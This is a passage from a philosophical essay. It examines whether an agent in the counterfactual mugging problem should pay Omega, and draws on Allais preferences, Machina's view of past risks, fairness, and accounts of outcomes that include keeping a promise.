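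A rich person could give because a poor person needs the money or because they might have been poor themselves. The first reason is concern for someone else, and the second is concern for oneself in a branch that did not happen. Alexander's route to morality starts from the second reason. Most people who give to charity can give the first reason, which Nesov's agent does not have.

### Risks that are already past

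In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina defended a more limited way for unrealised branches to affect a present choice. He was responding to an argument against people whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory. The best-known example of such preferences comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

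*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* adapts an example from Machina in which people draw one of a hundred tickets and learn the result in stages. Tickets 1 to 89 give a fixed prize, which is $1 million in one version of the game and nothing in the other. The other eleven tickets give a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Someone with Allais's preferences would plan to take the certain million in the first version and to gamble in the second. But once they know that they have one of the eleven tickets, they face the same choice in both versions.

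If only what can still happen matters, they must choose the same way in both versions and so depart from one of their plans. Machina rejects that assumption. In a passage that *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* quotes, he writes that a risk someone ran is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. Having missed a guaranteed million can affect how a person feels about gambling now.

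This supports paying by showing that a past risk could reasonably matter to someone. But it does not explain why an agent that maximises expected money should pay Omega. For such an agent, a missed prize adds the same amount to the value of every act it can now choose, so it does not affect the choice. In counterfactual mugging, heads matters because the prize on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Machina's person lets a past risk influence which future they prefer, whereas the payer accepts a worse future for the sake of a past risk.

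Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, allow past risks to matter only if they have changed what a person can still choose. If the option that a person originally thought best is still available, and there are no new options, it should still be one of the best. After Omega's coin lands tails, the gamble that the agent would have preferred is no longer available, so this condition neither requires nor rules out counting what would have happened on heads.

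Gul and Lantto's condition does rule out a common idea of fairness. In an example from the economist Peter Diamond, someone has to give a single good to either Robbie or Bobbie and does not mind who gets it. They would rather toss a coin than choose, because a coin gives both a chance. Suppose Robbie wins the toss, but they could toss again. Tossing a coin was the best option at the start and is still available, so by the condition another toss should be as good as giving Robbie the good. But most people would think Bobbie has already had a fair chance. Gul and Lantto set aside a similar example from Machina, about a mother, as a matter of fairness and perhaps less relevant to rational choice under uncertainty.

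Bradley and Stefánsson defend the preference for a coin toss in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. They argue that people can reasonably value chances for their own sake, and can value a 50% chance of a good at more than half the good's value. On this view, it can matter that Bobbie had a chance, even though he lost.

An agent facing Omega might similarly value having had a chance of $10,000. If it values this at more than $100 and follows evidential decision theory, it should pay on tails, because paying is evidence that Omega expected payment and that the chance was real. An agent that follows causal decision theory should still refuse, because paying now cannot create a chance in the past. An agent that values having had a chance wants more than money, so this defence of paying adds to its goal.

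### Putting the reason for paying into the outcome

One can also remove the conflict by counting everything the act achieves as part of the outcome, not just its effect on the agent's money. Suppose the traveller values keeping a promise at $1,500. Paying the $1,000 in town is then worth $500 and refusing is worth nothing, so paying is both the best act and part of the best policy.

This is a good description of many people, but like Schwarz's proposal in *On Functional Decision Theory* to change what agents care about, it gives the traveller a different goal. If a driver gave everyone a ride and both travellers had promised to pay, one who values promises would pay, but a selfish one would not, even if he followed the best policy.

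Defenders of expected utility theory have tried the same approach with Allais's example. If winning nothing after passing up a certain million brings regret, it is a worse outcome than winning nothing in a gamble that was risky anyway. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* replies that we can still imagine someone who cares only about money and has Allais's preferences. The selfish traveller in the later versions of Parfit's case serves the same purpose, having none of the feelings that would make the puzzle disappear.

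If any description of an outcome is allowed, the approach can justify any choice. It could justify paying Omega by giving a high value to "losing $100 while following the best policy", or refusing by giving a high value to "keeping $100 while ignoring the best policy". To prevent this, the philosopher John Broome counts a difference between outcomes only if it can make it rational to prefer one to the other. Keeping a promise plausibly passes this test. But the test does not settle the dispute between payers and refusers, because they would disagree about whether following the best policy passes it.

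*Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* (Verbeek, 2001) considers a stricter limit. Verbeek uses "consequentialism" for the principle that instrumental rationality requires choosing the act with the best outcome. Consequentialism assumes that considerations irrelevant to what an agent values should not affect the agent's choice, and that only what lies ahead should count. Verbeek argues that Machina's mother violates one of these assumptions, and that consequentialists cannot save her by including fairness in the outcome. If only what lies ahead counts, an earlier toss makes no difference.

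Although the two assumptions are central to consequentialism, Verbeek rejects them as requirements of rationality because they exclude guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation. Verbeek therefore does not conclude that the mother is irrational. The same reasoning applies to keeping a promise, which depends on something the traveller said in the desert. On Verbeek's view, a rational person could take the promise into account, even though a strict consequentialist could not.

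That helps a traveller who has made a promise more than it helps an agent facing Omega. The traveller made the promise in the actual world and can care about it without caring about branches that never happened, but Nesov's agent has promised nothing. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* offered the nearest substitute, arguing that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays when asked has to pay when asked. Before the toss, a selfish agent wants to be that sort of person only because it expects to make money that way. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. If the agent still values being that sort of person for its own sake, it has acquired a new goal.
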